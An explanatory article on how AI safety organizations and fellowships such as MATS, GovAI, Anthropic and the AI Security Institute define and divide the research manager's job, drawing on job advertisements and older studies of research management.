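# The Research Manager Role in AI Safety Organizations

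## What a research manager is and where the job exists

A research manager's main job in AI safety is to help researchers produce good work, rather than to do the research or set its agenda. AI safety is the study of how advanced artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and how people might prevent it, through technical work on AI systems and work on laws, standards and institutions. Research managers work in AI companies' safety teams, nonprofits, government and fellowship programs that train new researchers.

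The best-documented employer of research managers is MATS, a large AI safety research fellowship with offices in Berkeley and London. Fellows join for a fixed term, and each carries out a project under a mentor, an experienced researcher who supervises its content. According to one person who has worked as a research manager at MATS, the fellow and mentor by default meet for 30 minutes a week and discuss only what research the fellow has done and which tasks come next. The research manager helps the fellow with everything else, including keeping to the week's goals, preparing questions for the mentor, conflicts with collaborators, job applications and, quite commonly, trouble with sleep.

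### Direction, projects and people

Running research involves several kinds of responsibility, which organizations divide differently. Research direction means deciding which questions to study, which methods to use, and how to interpret the results. Project management means planning tasks, deadlines and resources, and following up on them. People management means being responsible for a person's performance, development, wellbeing and career.

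Suppose, for example, that a fellow has twelve weeks to find out whether a language model behaves better when it can tell that someone is testing it. Research direction includes deciding whether that question is worth twelve weeks and which method to use. The fellow could compare the model's answers to realistic and obviously artificial prompts, or look inside the network for signs that it recognizes a test. If the model behaves the same way on both sets of prompts, research direction also includes judging whether it failed to notice the test or noticed and behaved no differently.

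Project management starts with the schedule. The main experiment cannot run until the prompts exist, the fellow shares computing time with other people, and a workshop deadline falls in week ten. Somebody has to work out that the prompts must be ready by week four, reserve the computing time, and ask in week three how many the fellow has written. People management would cover different problems in the same weeks. The fellow may be exhausted, may need frank feedback about unclear writing, or may not know whether to apply for a doctorate or a job.

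Some decisions involve more than one role. If only half the prompts are ready by week four, the fellow could test one model instead of two and still meet the deadline, but the result would support a narrower conclusion. This is scoping, or deciding what a project will and will not try to do. A research manager can point out that the plan no longer fits the time left and press for a choice. Whoever sets the research direction still has to judge whether the smaller experiment answers the question.

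In a fellowship, the mentor and the fellow usually decide the research questions and methods together. In a permanent team, the research lead decides them. Some organizations call this person a technical lead. OpenAI's advertisement for a technical lead in safety research listed setting "research directions and strategies" as the first duty.

Writers on university science draw a similar division. McIntosh and Antes (2025), in *Evaluating and supporting leadership, management, and mentoring*, distinguish three roles in a research team:

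- The research leader sets the vision and strategy, secures resources, builds partnerships and creates a team in which people feel respected and supported.
- The research manager oversees daily operations, so that people carry out the work effectively, rigorously and responsibly.
- The research mentor helps individuals learn research skills, grow professionally and build careers.

In this framework, leaders attend to "what" and "why", and managers to "how" and "when". The signs of good management are that the team deals with its problems, projects advance and the data are trustworthy. McIntosh and Antes treat the roles as overlapping, and one person may hold all of them. Their paper focuses on one such person, the professor who heads a laboratory, but they note that laboratory managers, postdoctoral researchers and senior graduate students often take on part of the work.

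McIntosh and Antes's terms do not fit AI safety neatly. A mentor in an AI safety fellowship supervises the content of a project, which includes much of what they assign to the leader. The fellowship's research manager often provides the career advice and personal support that they assign largely to the mentor, though they also list wellbeing among the manager's duties. Their framework is conceptual, built from workplace psychology and studies of scientific teams, and they acknowledge that there is less research on leadership and management in science than on mentoring. The framework is useful for describing how an organization has divided the work, but it does not show whether dividing the work among several people produces better research than leaving it with one.

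### Where research managers work

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are the companies that build the most capable AI models. Their safety teams study how to keep those models reliable and under human control. OpenAI's *Research Program Manager, Alignment* describes the alignment team's task as ensuring that increasingly capable systems follow human intent and avoid catastrophic behavior. Research managers at these labs are responsible for employees, often in large technical teams.

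Research nonprofits produce knowledge for the public and decision-makers, and they do not sell AI products. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in London studies topics such as frontier model regulation and international cooperation, and advises governments, companies and civil society. When it advertised for a research manager in 2025, it had about 15 full-time researchers and expected to have more than 25 within a year or two.

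Government institutes give public officials a source of technical knowledge inside the state. Britain's AI Security Institute says in *Our Research Agenda* that its purpose is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. Its staff test frontier models before release and study ways to make them safer.

Fellowship programs bring new people into the field by giving them a temporary place, supervision and usually money. MATS runs a 12-week main program, after which the strongest fellows can continue for another 6 to 12 months. GovAI, which also belongs in the previous category, twice a year brings 40 to 50 people to London for three months, and it receives nearly 20,000 applications a year for about 100 places. Some research management posts at these programs are also temporary. An April 2026 listing, *Research Manager, AI Governance*, offered part-time,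 fixed-term work guiding 8 to 14 fellows.

### One title, several jobs

The MATS practitioner who described the 30-minute mentor meetings prefers to call the fellowship job "research coach" because it is mostly one-to-one support. The practitioner also advises applicants to check what each post involves, citing a former colleague, Cameron Holmes, whose work changed significantly while the title stayed the same. Holmes's Effective Altruism Forum profile records a move from senior research manager at MATS to research manager in the AI Security Institute's alignment team.

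In May 2025, the AI Security Institute advertised for a research manager to oversee a staff of complexity theorists, game theorists, learning theorists and machine learning scientists (*Research Manager*, 2025). The manager would give them regular feedback and coaching, and find and recruit more of them, including world experts in narrow specialties. Geoffrey Irving, then the institute's chief scientist, led the research itself, but the institute still wanted a manager with hands-on experience of research or research engineering on large language models.

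Research managers in fellowship programs have a different focus. MATS, in its *Research Manager* posting updated in October 2026, asks its managers to talk with fellows and mentors about what each project needs, comment on drafts, make sure a workable plan exists, advise on careers, and build and maintain MATS's own systems. Managers can specialize in theory, engineering, management or communication, so their weeks can look quite different. One London manager divided fifteen points among the skills of the role, giving six to people management, four to research supervision, three to project management and two to life coaching, and reported that colleagues' allocations looked very different.

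GovAI uses the title for two posts. The manager described in *Research Manager* supports the organization's own researchers. This manager brings in new staff, matches them with mentors, tracks goals, helps with hiring, organizes seminars, and works with an editor on quality control and publication. Much of the work involves building systems for the whole research staff. The manager described in *Research Manager (UK Fellowships)* coaches 10 to 15 fellows in each cohort, meets each of them weekly, and makes sure they set clear goals and timelines for their projects and job searches. Supervisors are mainly responsible for feedback on the fellows' work. The fellowship manager also helps decide who gets a fellowship by grading applications and interviewing candidates.

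At Anthropic, the title means managing a technical team. Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Manager, Interpretability* describes a manager for researchers who study the internal workings of language models. The manager works with a research lead and is responsible for execution, careers, performance and recruitment. Anthropic had no opening for this job on the team and was only collecting expressions of interest. In 2024 it had advertised a similar job under the title *Team Manager, Interpretability*.

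| Employer | Whom the manager supports | Main work | Advertised annual pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Fellows and their mentors | Planning, feedback, career advice, internal projects | $130,000–180,000 in Berkeley; £85,000–130,000 in London |
| GovAI, fellowships | 10–15 fellows per cohort | Weekly coaching, selection, events | £83,000–105,000 |
| GovAI, own staff | About 15 researchers, with growth planned | Onboarding, goal tracking, research operations | £71,000–93,000 in London |
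| AI Security Institute | Staff theorists and machine learning scientists | People management, coaching, recruitment | £105,000–145,000 |
| Anthropic | Interpretability researchers and engineers | Execution, performance, careers, recruitment | $340,000–425,000, before equity |

All five rows are based on job advertisements, which are good evidence of how an employer plans to divide the work but weaker evidence of what a manager does after a year in the job. The advertised jobs still differ enough to matter to anyone comparing vacancies. The lowest salary Anthropic lists is nearly twice the highest that MATS offers an ordinary research manager in Berkeley. Anthropic also requires a record of leading highly technical teams, whereas MATS accepts several other kinds of experience.

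### Related job titles

Several neighboring jobs share some of these duties. A program manager runs a program for everyone in it. MATS's *Extension Program Manager* posting lists onboarding, workshops, selection and outcome surveys among the duties, while research managers "own the individual fellow relationship". A technical program manager plans and tracks the work of a technical team. The AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* posting of August 2026 covers scope, milestones, dependencies and the removal of obstacles, but does not mention managing staff performance or careers. A university research administrator handles budgets, grant paperwork and compliance for the principal investigator, the academic in charge of a project, according to Northwestern University's *Administrative Research Personnel* page. The principal investigator directs the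 research and, under the rules in Northwestern's *Principal Investigator (PI)*, remains responsible for its finances and compliance.

In European universities, the title "research manager" refers to work much closer to the administrator's job. *A Structured Roadmap for implementation of RM 1 to RM 4*, by O'Regan and O'Leary, uses it as an umbrella term for people who enable and support research in any organization, such as grant officers, contract managers, data stewards, ethics advisers and technology transfer officers. Many of these people never manage a researcher. A job search for the title will return their posts alongside the AI safety ones.

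## How labs and research institutes divide leadership of a team

In a permanent research team, someone has to choose the questions, run the plan, judge how well people are doing and hire new staff. The people who do these jobs also need a way to settle disagreements. AI safety organizations divide this work in three main ways:

- In a paired arrangement, a research lead sets the direction, and a manager runs the plan and looks after the people.
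- In a combined arrangement, one person leads both the research and the people.
- In a support arrangement, researchers and their directors keep most of the decisions, and a manager provides systems, feedback and practical help.

| | Paired | Combined | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets direction | Research lead, with advice from the manager | Team leader | Researchers and directors |
| Runs the plan | Manager | Team leader, or someone the leader appoints | Researchers, while the manager tracks goals |
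| Judges performance | Manager | Team leader | Usually someone other than the manager |
| Hires | Manager runs the process, with the lead | Team leader | Directors, with the manager's help |
| Settles disagreements | Lead and manager together, or an executive above them | Team leader | Researcher or director |

Real jobs often mix these arrangements. Job advertisements almost never cover disagreements, so the bottom row is an inference from the powers each person holds.

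### A research lead paired with a manager

The clearest example of pairing technical leads with managers is Anthropic's interpretability team, which had three subteams in 2024. Each needed expertise in research and engineering, and as the subteams grew, they also needed project and people management. In the job advertisement *Team Manager, Interpretability*, Anthropic wrote that leading a larger team in all four disciplines was too much for one person to sustain, so it preferred to match technical leads with managers. In another version of the advertisement, *Research Manager, Interpretability*, it sought two managers to work with the leads of two subteams.

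The argument for dividing leadership depends on the size of the team. Neel Nanda, who now leads a team at Google DeepMind, said on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, that he was about the fourth person to join the Anthropic team and that it had more than 25 people by 2025. A leader who meets each of four colleagues for half an hour a week spends two hours in these meetings. With 25 colleagues, the meetings take more than twelve hours, which leaves less time for interviewing candidates and reading results.

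Under the division that Anthropic described as its default in 2024, the manager handled careers and performance, ran recruitment, and improved routines such as research and code reviews. The technical lead was mainly responsible for the team's direction, while the manager helped set priorities and plan how to turn the research agenda into practical work. Anthropic said it had seen other divisions succeed but did not describe them.

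In a later advertisement, undated but written after the team's 2025 papers, Anthropic involved the manager more in the research. It listed direction among the things the manager and lead would work on together, and dropped the earlier statement that the manager was not primarily responsible for it. The manager also had to set a high standard for the speed and quality of the team's work, and to "maintain a deep understanding" of its technical content. In 2024, applicants unfamiliar with the team's research had needed only the motivation to learn about it, and a year of technical experience had been an advantage, but Anthropic now wanted a background in machine learning or a related field.

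The research lead in this later version is an individual contributor, an employee who does technical work and manages nobody. Researchers would therefore answer to the manager for their performance, even though the lead has more influence over what they study. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *EOI*, an AI-generated summary of a 2026 version of the advertisement, describes the same pairing. The manager's duties are much the same and evidently still include a deep understanding of the research, though a summary is poor evidence for small changes in wording.

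One likely reason for that requirement is that outsiders find research performance hard to judge. An experiment can take three months because the problem is difficult or because the researcher is disorganized. A manager who can't tell which has to ask the lead, who then does part of the job the manager was meant to take over.

The AI Security Institute's alignment team planned a similar division in 2025, between Geoffrey Irving and a research manager. The institute promised the team "huge amounts of autonomy" to pursue its own ideas, and the team also recommended outside research for funding and supervised it. The workstream leader and the institute's research directors would coach the manager. Several people besides the manager could therefore influence what a researcher worked on.

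Neither employer explains what happens when the lead and the manager disagree. Older research on engineering teams offers some guidance, because many engineers have worked for two bosses. In a matrix organization, engineers report to both a project manager, who is responsible for schedule and budget, and a functional manager, who heads a technical discipline and is responsible for technical quality. Katz and Allen (1981), in *Project Performance and the Locus of Influence in the R&D Matrix*, studied 104 such teams in ten organizations, including companies, nonprofits and government laboratories. Team members rated which manager had more influence over the details of their work, their pay and promotion, their assignment to the project, and the wider organization. More senior managers separately rated how well each project was performing.

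Katz and Allen found that projects performed best when both managers appeared to share influence inside the team. The result was clear when they combined the three internal areas. It fell just short of statistical significance for the details of project work alone, and influence over assignments made no difference. But for influence in the wider organization, projects did best when the project manager was the more powerful of the two, and worst when the two were equal.

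Project managers might have gained power because their projects were succeeding, so Katz and Allen looked separately at managers who had held the post for less than two years, which they considered too short a time to build a reputation from that project. The pattern remained, with projects under a dominant project manager averaging 3.56 on a five-point scale, against 3.07 where the two managers had equal influence.

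Anthropic gives most of the technical judgment to the research lead and responsibility for performance to the manager. In almost 80% of the projects Katz and Allen studied, by contrast, the functional manager, who was responsible for technical quality, also had more influence over pay and promotion. Katz and Allen argued that engineers in a conflict tend to follow whichever boss appears to control their pay. An engineer who hears about a raise from only one manager may never learn that the other had a say, so a research lead with no visible part in reviews could lose influence over the research.

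This is a plausible warning for AI safety teams, but the evidence is indirect. The study is 45 years old, measured performance through senior managers' opinions, and mostly concerned engineers developing technology to a schedule and budget. It still supports making one person clearly responsible for representing the team to the rest of the organization. In Anthropic's advertisements, the manager communicates the team's results to other teams and to leadership, but Anthropic does not say which of the team's two leaders has more influence there.

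### Giving scientists rank without staff

A research lead who manages nobody needs another source of authority. Industrial laboratories tried to provide one with the dual ladder, a system with separate promotion tracks for managers and for scientists and engineers. Employers promised equal status and rewards at matching levels. *Exploring the Dynamics of Dual Ladders* (Katz, Tushman and Allen, 1990) reports that companies had used the system for more than forty years. They introduced it because good scientists often became managers when they saw no other way to gain pay and prestige. The laboratory then lost their technical work, and some of them managed badly.

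The two ladders were seldom equal in practice. Promotion in management usually brought more staff and power, while promotion on the technical ladder brought more freedom to choose one's work, often with less influence over the organization. Some employers also moved unsuccessful managers onto the technical ladder, or used it to placate people they had passed over for management, which could make a technical promotion look like a "consolation prize" to staff.

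Katz and colleagues also followed the technical staff of one large laboratory for five years. Among engineers aged 27 to 45 whose supervisors rose on the technical ladder, 10 of 24 also rose on it. The rate was below 10% for engineers whose supervisors rose in management, stayed where they were or left. Some supervisors were "gatekeepers", with unusually strong contacts both inside and outside the laboratory. All but one of them went into management, so the technical ladder lost most of the people whose connections might have given it influence. *The Influence of Supervisory Promotion and Network Location on Subordinate Careers* (1995), a version of the same research, reported that the link between supervisors' and subordinates' technical promotions was strongest in research. The groups were small, and the laboratory may not have been typical.

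Many engineers cared more about interesting projects than about either kind of promotion. In a 1986 study, Thomas Allen and Ralph Katz asked 2,157 engineers and managers in nine American organizations about their career preferences. According to Dave Delay's blog post *Dual Ladder Delusion* (2006), 45.8% preferred interesting projects regardless of promotion, 32.6% preferred management and 21.6% preferred the technical ladder. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare give similar figures of 48%, 32% and 20% for ten organizations. Older staff were especially likely to choose the projects. However, Allen and Katz acknowledged in *The treble ladder revisited* (1991) that the survey was done at a single point in time, so it could not show whether people's preferences changed with age or the generations had always differed.

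AI companies now have technical jobs with considerable authority. OpenAI's *Technical Lead, Safety Research* sets goals and milestones for new research directions, develops difficult evaluations to measure progress, and personally leads exploratory work. OpenAI wants someone who has led large research efforts, and offers $460,000 to $555,000 a year. It lists no responsibility for performance reviews or careers, which someone else presumably handles, though OpenAI does not say who.

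### One person for research and people

Nanda is the sole leader of his team at Google DeepMind. He joined expecting to be an individual researcher, but the team's lead stepped down a few months later, and Nanda gradually took over. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, wrote that Nanda had no management experience at the time. Nanda did not know whether he would be good at the job, but in 2025 he thought it had gone "reasonably well".

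This was partly a matter of temperament. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he enjoys managing and supervising people, whereas many researchers do it grudgingly. He also thought he could achieve more by making 10 to 20 other researchers better than by working alone. Unlike many of the engineers in Allen and Katz's survey, he did not have to choose between management and interesting research. The same arrangement might have worked badly for the whole team if the vacancy had gone to a researcher who disliked supervising.

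A combined leader can recruit people they want to do research with. Nanda persuaded Josh Engels to leave his doctorate in interpretability a few years early and hired him. Nanda said he tries to give his staff some autonomy, and that their development also makes his own work easier. The interview does not cover how he conducts performance reviews or what he does when a researcher rejects his judgment.

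A leader who both directs research and manages people can still delegate some of the work. Nanda, for example, credited Arthur Conmy with running the applied interpretability team, which develops methods for Google DeepMind's products. Google DeepMind's wider safety group has also created a small engineering team to speed up everyone's research.

When one person is both research lead and manager, no separate manager can block their decisions within the team, but they can still disagree with people elsewhere in the company. Nanda, speaking about large organizations in general, said that important or disputed decisions go to increasingly senior people until they reach someone with the power to decide. A research lead and a separate manager who could not agree could also refer their dispute to more senior people.

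When the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, advertised for a *Manager (Technical Governance Team)* in September 2025, it left the balance between management and research open. The team studies the technical side of AI regulation and policy. The manager could build relationships with policymakers and AI company staff, review work before publication, keep projects on schedule and run hiring rounds. MIRI listed research contributions as a "bonus" and was willing to consider people who wanted only some of these duties.

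The job could combine research and management or be closer to pure management, depending on whom MIRI hired. The advertisement does not assign responsibility for research direction, but MIRI wanted the manager to support the team's existing directions and keep its work consistent with the institute's wider goals. The manager could therefore have considerable influence over the research without writing any of it.

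These titles can be fluid. Lisa Thiergart joined MIRI as a research manager in summer 2023, founded its technical governance team in February 2024 and then led it. MIRI's website lists her as a former research lead.

The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit in San Francisco, gives one manager most of the same responsibilities, under a Research Director. According to its *Research Manager* (2026), the director provides the overall vision and the manager turns it into priorities for the team. The manager also diagnoses failing experiments, proposes new ones, contributes to papers, assigns tasks and deadlines, evaluates performance and helps with hiring. The center gives the most weight to research ability and will consider a strong researcher who has mentored people but never formally managed a team.

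This manager has much more technical authority than the one in Anthropic's 2024 advertisement. A researcher whose experiment fails could take the problem to the same manager who will later review their performance. The manager will know the work well when reviewing it, but the researcher may hesitate to admit how badly it is going.

### A manager who supports the researchers

GovAI leaves more responsibility with its researchers. Its 2025 research manager would help them choose useful projects, mainly by making sure they received thoughtful feedback and consulted people with relevant knowledge. The manager would also hold regular one-to-ones with Research Scholars, who have one-year posts, and possibly with other researchers. GovAI wanted these meetings to provide guidance, professional development and accountability.

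At GovAI, a research manager's accountability does not necessarily come with authority. GovAI does not list formal performance decisions among the manager's duties. The manager also does not control hiring, but works with the Director of Policy and Research to find promising candidates and would "ideally" contribute to their evaluation. When Research Scholars apply for permanent research jobs at GovAI, the manager coordinates the applications.

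Setting research direction is mostly outside the manager's role at GovAI, but managers with strong research backgrounds could offer strategic input and help establish new areas of research. GovAI, like MIRI, therefore let the job expand with the manager's knowledge, although GovAI's post started with less authority.

Growth seems to encourage organizations to create these roles. GovAI was expanding its research staff when it advertised the post, and FAR.AI, another AI safety research organization, planned to double its technical staff from 15 to 30. In *Head of Engineering (Research)*, FAR.AI sought someone to introduce systems for managing people and projects as it grew from three research pods (small teams) to five. Conversation may be enough for 15 researchers to keep track of one another's work, but 30 will have more trouble, even if every pod has a good lead.

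Program managers provide related support in larger institutions. People hired through OpenAI's *Research Program Manager* listing join research teams and help coordinate their work, including work on alignment and safety. The alignment team's program manager handles two to four special projects at a time. For each one, OpenAI expects this person to turn vague goals into a plan with milestones, named owners and decision points. The job also includes following up on pending decisions, helping researchers who are stuck and scheduling meetings. OpenAI does not list setting the team's research direction or judging researchers' performance among the duties.

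The AI Security Institute gives its technical program managers more say in the research. It sought someone for its cyber and autonomous systems team who could help define the questions, recommend technical work and ensure that the research met rigorous empirical standards. It wanted this person to influence researchers "through competence and service, not authority or process". The program manager also needs to know whom to approach about unresolved problems, and when.

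Support managers of this kind can affect research substantially, but their influence depends on whether others are willing to listen. A researcher can ignore advice from a program manager more easily than advice from someone who will decide on their promotion, but may also find it easier to be frank with a person who does not control their pay.

### A project that may have stalled

Suppose a researcher has spent five months developing a test to predict whether an AI model will deceive users after release. The test worked for one model and failed for the next two. The researcher thinks better questions will fix it and wants another two months. The research lead thinks the project has stalled.

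In Anthropic's paired arrangement, the lead would be mainly responsible for judging the idea, including whether the questions were poor or models behave too differently for any such test to work. The manager would consider what the team would give up by spending another two months on it, including any project that is waiting for this researcher. The manager would also have to judge the researcher's performance separately from the result, since five months of careful work on an unsuccessful idea may still deserve a good review.

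The lead and manager could give conflicting messages. The lead might advise the researcher to stop just after the manager has said that a finished paper would help at the next review. If Katz and Allen were right about engineers with two bosses, the researcher would probably continue. The lead and manager need to agree on a position before either presents it as a decision. They might allow three weeks for a new set of questions, specify the result that would justify continuing, and assure the researcher that the review will not depend on the outcome. If they cannot agree on that, someone above them will have to decide.

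A single leader such as Nanda could make the decision in one conversation, weighing the idea, the schedule and the researcher's development together. But a leader who thinks the project has failed would also be judging the researcher, who may therefore give up a good argument too soon. The leader may also be wrong about the science, and no second manager has the job of questioning the decision.

At the Center for AI Safety, the research manager could investigate the failed tests directly. If the manager found that the later models had received a faulty version of the questions, the project would deserve another try. If the experiment was sound, the manager's duties include pushing back on "low-value side quests". The researcher could still take a serious disagreement to the Research Director, whose priorities the manager is applying.

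GovAI's support manager would probably notice the problem through missed goals or in a one-to-one. The manager could arrange for an expert to examine the results and help the researcher weigh spending two more months on the test against starting something else. The advertised role doesn't let the manager end the project against the researcher's wishes, so that decision would stay with the researcher or a research director.

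A program manager at the AI Security Institute could go further and recommend stopping the work, since the institute wanted someone confident enough to do so. OpenAI's program manager could write a short memo listing the choices, name the person who must decide, and follow up until they did. Both would still need someone with authority over the research to act. If that person is busy and the researcher remains hopeful, the work may continue for the extra two months without anyone having decided that it should.

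## How fellowship programs divide work between mentor and research manager

The mentor, research manager and fellow may have no working connection outside the fellowship. The mentor often has a research job at another organization, the research manager works for the program, and the fellow will probably stop working with both within a year. Neither the mentor nor the manager sees all of the fellow's work, so the fellowship depends heavily on what the three tell one another.

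In most programs, the exchange among them looks roughly like this:

| | Gives | Receives | Usually knows best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellow | Most of the research work | Supervision, practical help, a start in the field | What happened this week and what got in the way |
| Mentor | Technical advice, judgment about direction, endorsements | Help with research, news of the project | Whether the question is worth asking and the result is convincing |
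| Research manager | Planning, follow-up, feedback, career and personal support | Information from both sides | How the whole group is getting on, and what the program requires |

A mentor may see little of a fellow's week. In its retrospective on the winter 2023–24 program, MATS reported that the median fellow spent two hours a week communicating with their mentor. That is enough time to discuss a result, but the fellow may not want to use any of it to explain that they lost two days to a quarrel with a collaborator.

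Several mentors told MATS that managers had filled this gap. One said a manager's updates revealed small problems and signs of dissatisfaction that the mentor would otherwise have noticed much later or not at all. Another switched from group to individual meetings after a manager passed on what the fellows thought. Managers also knew what MATS expected in its compulsory written assignments, so mentors could comment on the ideas and leave the format to the managers.

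### From optional coaching to research management

MATS began with Scholar Support, a more distant form of help that it introduced in winter 2022–23, when it called its fellows "scholars". Staff met fellows one-to-one to discuss research plans, careers, productivity and communication. They took over some of the brainstorming, goal-setting and conflict resolution that mentors would otherwise have handled, and offered coaching that mentors do not usually provide, such as reminders about commitments.

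Fellows chose whether to book these sessions. In summer 2023, by MATS's count, 49 of 60 fellows booked at least one, but ten of them used half the hours. An optional service depends on fellows recognizing a problem and being willing to ask for help. Scholar Support staff also rarely met mentors, so most of what they knew about a mentor's plans came from the fellow.

In autumn 2023, a MATS coordinator in London and Ethan Perez, a mentor who worked at Anthropic, tried something different with Perez's fellows, who were continuing their projects after the main program. Each fellow had to attend a weekly check-in with a member of MATS staff, which according to MATS covered four questions:

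- How is the project going?
- What are the main bottlenecks?
- Have the fellow's computing needs changed?
- Does the fellow have any feedback for Perez?

The staff member condensed the answers into a weekly report for Perez. MATS called this research management. Perez said the notes added "almost all of the value of my 1:1 check-ins" with fellows, and wished the reports had started sooner. MATS made research management its main form of individual support that winter. Of the 56 fellows who answered its final survey, 92% had met with a research manager at least once.

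Perez was a mentor who helped run the trial he praised, and MATS did not compare his group with a similar one that kept the old service. The pilot also made meetings compulsory, moved the conversation closer to the research, gave the mentor reports, and had one person follow the whole group, all at the same time. A MATS staff member later gave most of the credit to the compulsory meetings, arguing that managers now approached every fellow instead of waiting for someone to bring them a problem. That is plausible, but Perez's comments were about the information in the reports.

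### One manager for each mentor's group

Under Scholar Support, two fellows with the same mentor could have different coaches. MATS found that this made common problems difficult to identify.

A manager who talks to all of a mentor's fellows can find a shared cause of delays that separate coaches might mistake for personal failings. Suppose a mentor supervises four fellows, and each tells a different coach that an experiment is late. One coach recommends a more realistic schedule, another suggests a smaller experiment, and the other two help with concentration. This advice may be sensible, but a manager who talks to all four fellows could discover that each is waiting for the mentor to approve a design, and could ask the mentor to review designs every Monday.

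The manager also learns what the mentor wants. Before adopting the new model, MATS pointed out that mentors' research interests change during a program and that fellows would benefit if support staff understood those changes. A manager who hears that a mentor has lost interest in one type of experiment can ask whether a fellow's plan for the next month still makes sense. MATS thought this link would be especially useful for remote mentors, because the manager could see fellows in person and summarize a complicated situation for the mentor.

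Giving one person all the work also has drawbacks. A manager who misunderstands the mentor may give the same bad advice to everyone in the group, and a fellow who dislikes the manager has no separate coach to turn to. Managers' styles also differ. After the winter program, one mentor wanted to try a different manager to see which approach worked best, though every other mentor who answered the question wanted to keep their current manager.

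### Programs that choose the fellow before the mentor

At MATS, mentors help choose the fellows they will supervise, so a mentor and fellow already share a research interest when a research manager starts working with them. In its 2023 fellowship in Cambridge, England, ERA (the Existential Risk Alliance) instead accepted fellows who did not yet have mentors, and gave its research managers much of the responsibility for getting projects started.

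ERA's managers hired the fellows, advised them on their research proposals and helped find them mentors. They also helped each fellow explain the project's theory of change, which is how the research was supposed to reduce risk. The mentor could then adjust the project's scope before the fellowship began. During the fellowship, the mentor discussed the specialist research and gave feedback on the output. The manager followed progress, dealt with bottlenecks, improved communication between fellow and mentor, and sometimes advised on the subject itself.

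ERA's research managers could influence a project considerably before a mentor saw it. A manager who encouraged a fellow to study regulation instead of technical testing would also have changed which mentors were suitable. ERA originally called the job "Cause Area Lead", which suggests more authority over a subject than "research manager" does.

A majority of ERA's fellows answered its anonymous survey, though ERA warned that dissatisfied fellows may have been less likely to respond. Most respondents found discussions about the content of their research considerably more valuable with mentors than with managers, but some said a manager's knowledge had profoundly shaped their project. Respondents also suggested more meetings with the mentor and manager together. Some thought parts of the fellowship could have been more professional, and ERA cited its lack of a standard way to approach possible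 mentors as an example.

Pivotal Research, a London program, at first divided the work in much the same way as ERA. For its winter 2025 fellowship, it advertised for managers to help select fellows, refine their proposals and pair them with mentors. The two models may be connected, since Tilman Räuker, who co-wrote ERA's account of its model, was a contact for Pivotal's vacancy.

For its 2025 Q3 fellowship, Pivotal Research introduced a "mentor-first approach", in which candidates applied to work with particular researchers (*Applications open Pivotal 2025 Q3 Research Fellowship*, 2025). Pivotal expected projects to be well defined from the start, because the mentors had already thought about which research would be valuable. By 2026, Pivotal offered fellows a weekly one-to-one meeting with an external mentor and weekly support from a manager, who helped with scoping, obstacles and career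 plans.

A program that chooses mentors before fellows is likely to give fellows better-informed supervision early on, but it may exclude a good idea that interests none of the available mentors. A program that chooses fellows first can accept such an idea if a manager recognizes its value and finds someone to supervise it.

### Current divisions of the work

According to GovAI's 2026 advertisement for the London fellowships, the research manager collects project suggestions, recruits supervisors and pairs them with incoming fellows. Fellows spend their first two weeks deciding what to work on, with advice from the supervisor, the manager and other people at GovAI, so the manager can influence a project before the fellow has settled on it.

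The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI), a nonprofit that runs fellowships in Cambridge, Massachusetts, separates the roles more strictly. According to its 2026 job advertisement, *Research Manager, AI Safety*, mentors and fellows "own" the research directions and objectives. The manager can help debug the research, organize the literature and develop methods for experiments, but may become a co-author only if the contribution is substantial and the mentor and fellow agree. CBAI warns applicants that they will probably be dissatisfied if they mainly want to build their own research reputation.

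When CBAI's manager helps with methods, they can also influence the direction of the research. For example, recommending a different comparison group may change what the experiment can show. Under CBAI's rule, the mentor and fellow make the final decision, but a fellow who meets with the manager more often than with the mentor may adopt the suggestion before the mentor hears about it.

Principles of Intelligence, which runs the PIBBSS Fellowship, puts the manager closer to the fellow's daily work. For its 2026–27 program in Cape Town, it advertised for someone to supervise about 24 fellows day to day, set expectations and coordinate feedback alongside their mentors. Many PIBBSS fellows arrive without a fixed project and develop one with the mentor. The manager reports to the program's director and writes reports intended to improve the program, whereas Perez's weekly updates cover individual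 fellows.

At MATS, the job can now include joining a research team in a supporting role. Under its October 2026 job posting, managers are expected to organize and lead research meetings, and those with management expertise can help mentors manage people. Some managers have co-authored papers they supported. Managers also occasionally influence which mentors a program offers. Daniel Filan, a senior research manager, wrote in a MATS recruitment post that he had helped run mentor selection.

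The differences are greatest before a fellowship begins:

| Program | Manager helps select fellows | Manager helps find or match mentors | Manager's part in the research once it starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERA, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Tracks progress, sometimes advises on content |
| Pivotal, winter 2025 | Yes | Yes | Weekly check-ins, attention to quality |
| GovAI, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Goals, timelines and support; supervisor leads on feedback |
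| CBAI, 2026 | Yes | Not a listed duty | Feedback and help with methods; mentor and fellow set direction |
| PIBBSS, 2026–27 | Not a listed duty | Not a listed duty | Daily supervision alongside the mentor |
| MATS, 2026 | Not a listed duty | Not a listed duty | Planning, feedback, research meetings |

Apart from ERA's account, the table relies on job advertisements. A manager may do more than the advertisement lists, as Filan's work on mentor selection shows.

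### Managers of research managers

As MATS grew, it added senior research managers who lead teams of other managers. According to the *Senior Research Manager* posting updated in December 2025, a new senior manager leads three or four colleagues, and together the team supports roughly 20 to 64 fellows. The October 2026 posting gives a range of one to four colleagues. Outside candidates can start at this level only in rare cases.

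Senior managers meet one-to-one each week with the managers on their team to discuss fellows' progress and give advice. They are responsible for the team's results, which MATS measures by feedback from fellows and mentors and by the completion of required assignments. They also meet weekly with the research director, the London director or both to request resources and identify fellows and projects at risk. Some continue to support fellows directly.

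Cameron Holmes took on this job in London. In *About my Job*, a personal account of work at MATS in 2025, Holmes described supporting half as many fellows as before and handling difficult questions that other managers escalated, whether about a fellow or a mentor. Holmes also ran weekly meetings where the London managers discussed hard cases without identifying the people involved.

This arrangement gives an inexperienced manager someone to consult about a problem. If a mentor has canceled three meetings, for example, a senior manager may know whether to contact the mentor or involve a director. The arrangement also means information about a fellow can reach people the fellow has never spoken to.

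### Confidentiality and evaluation

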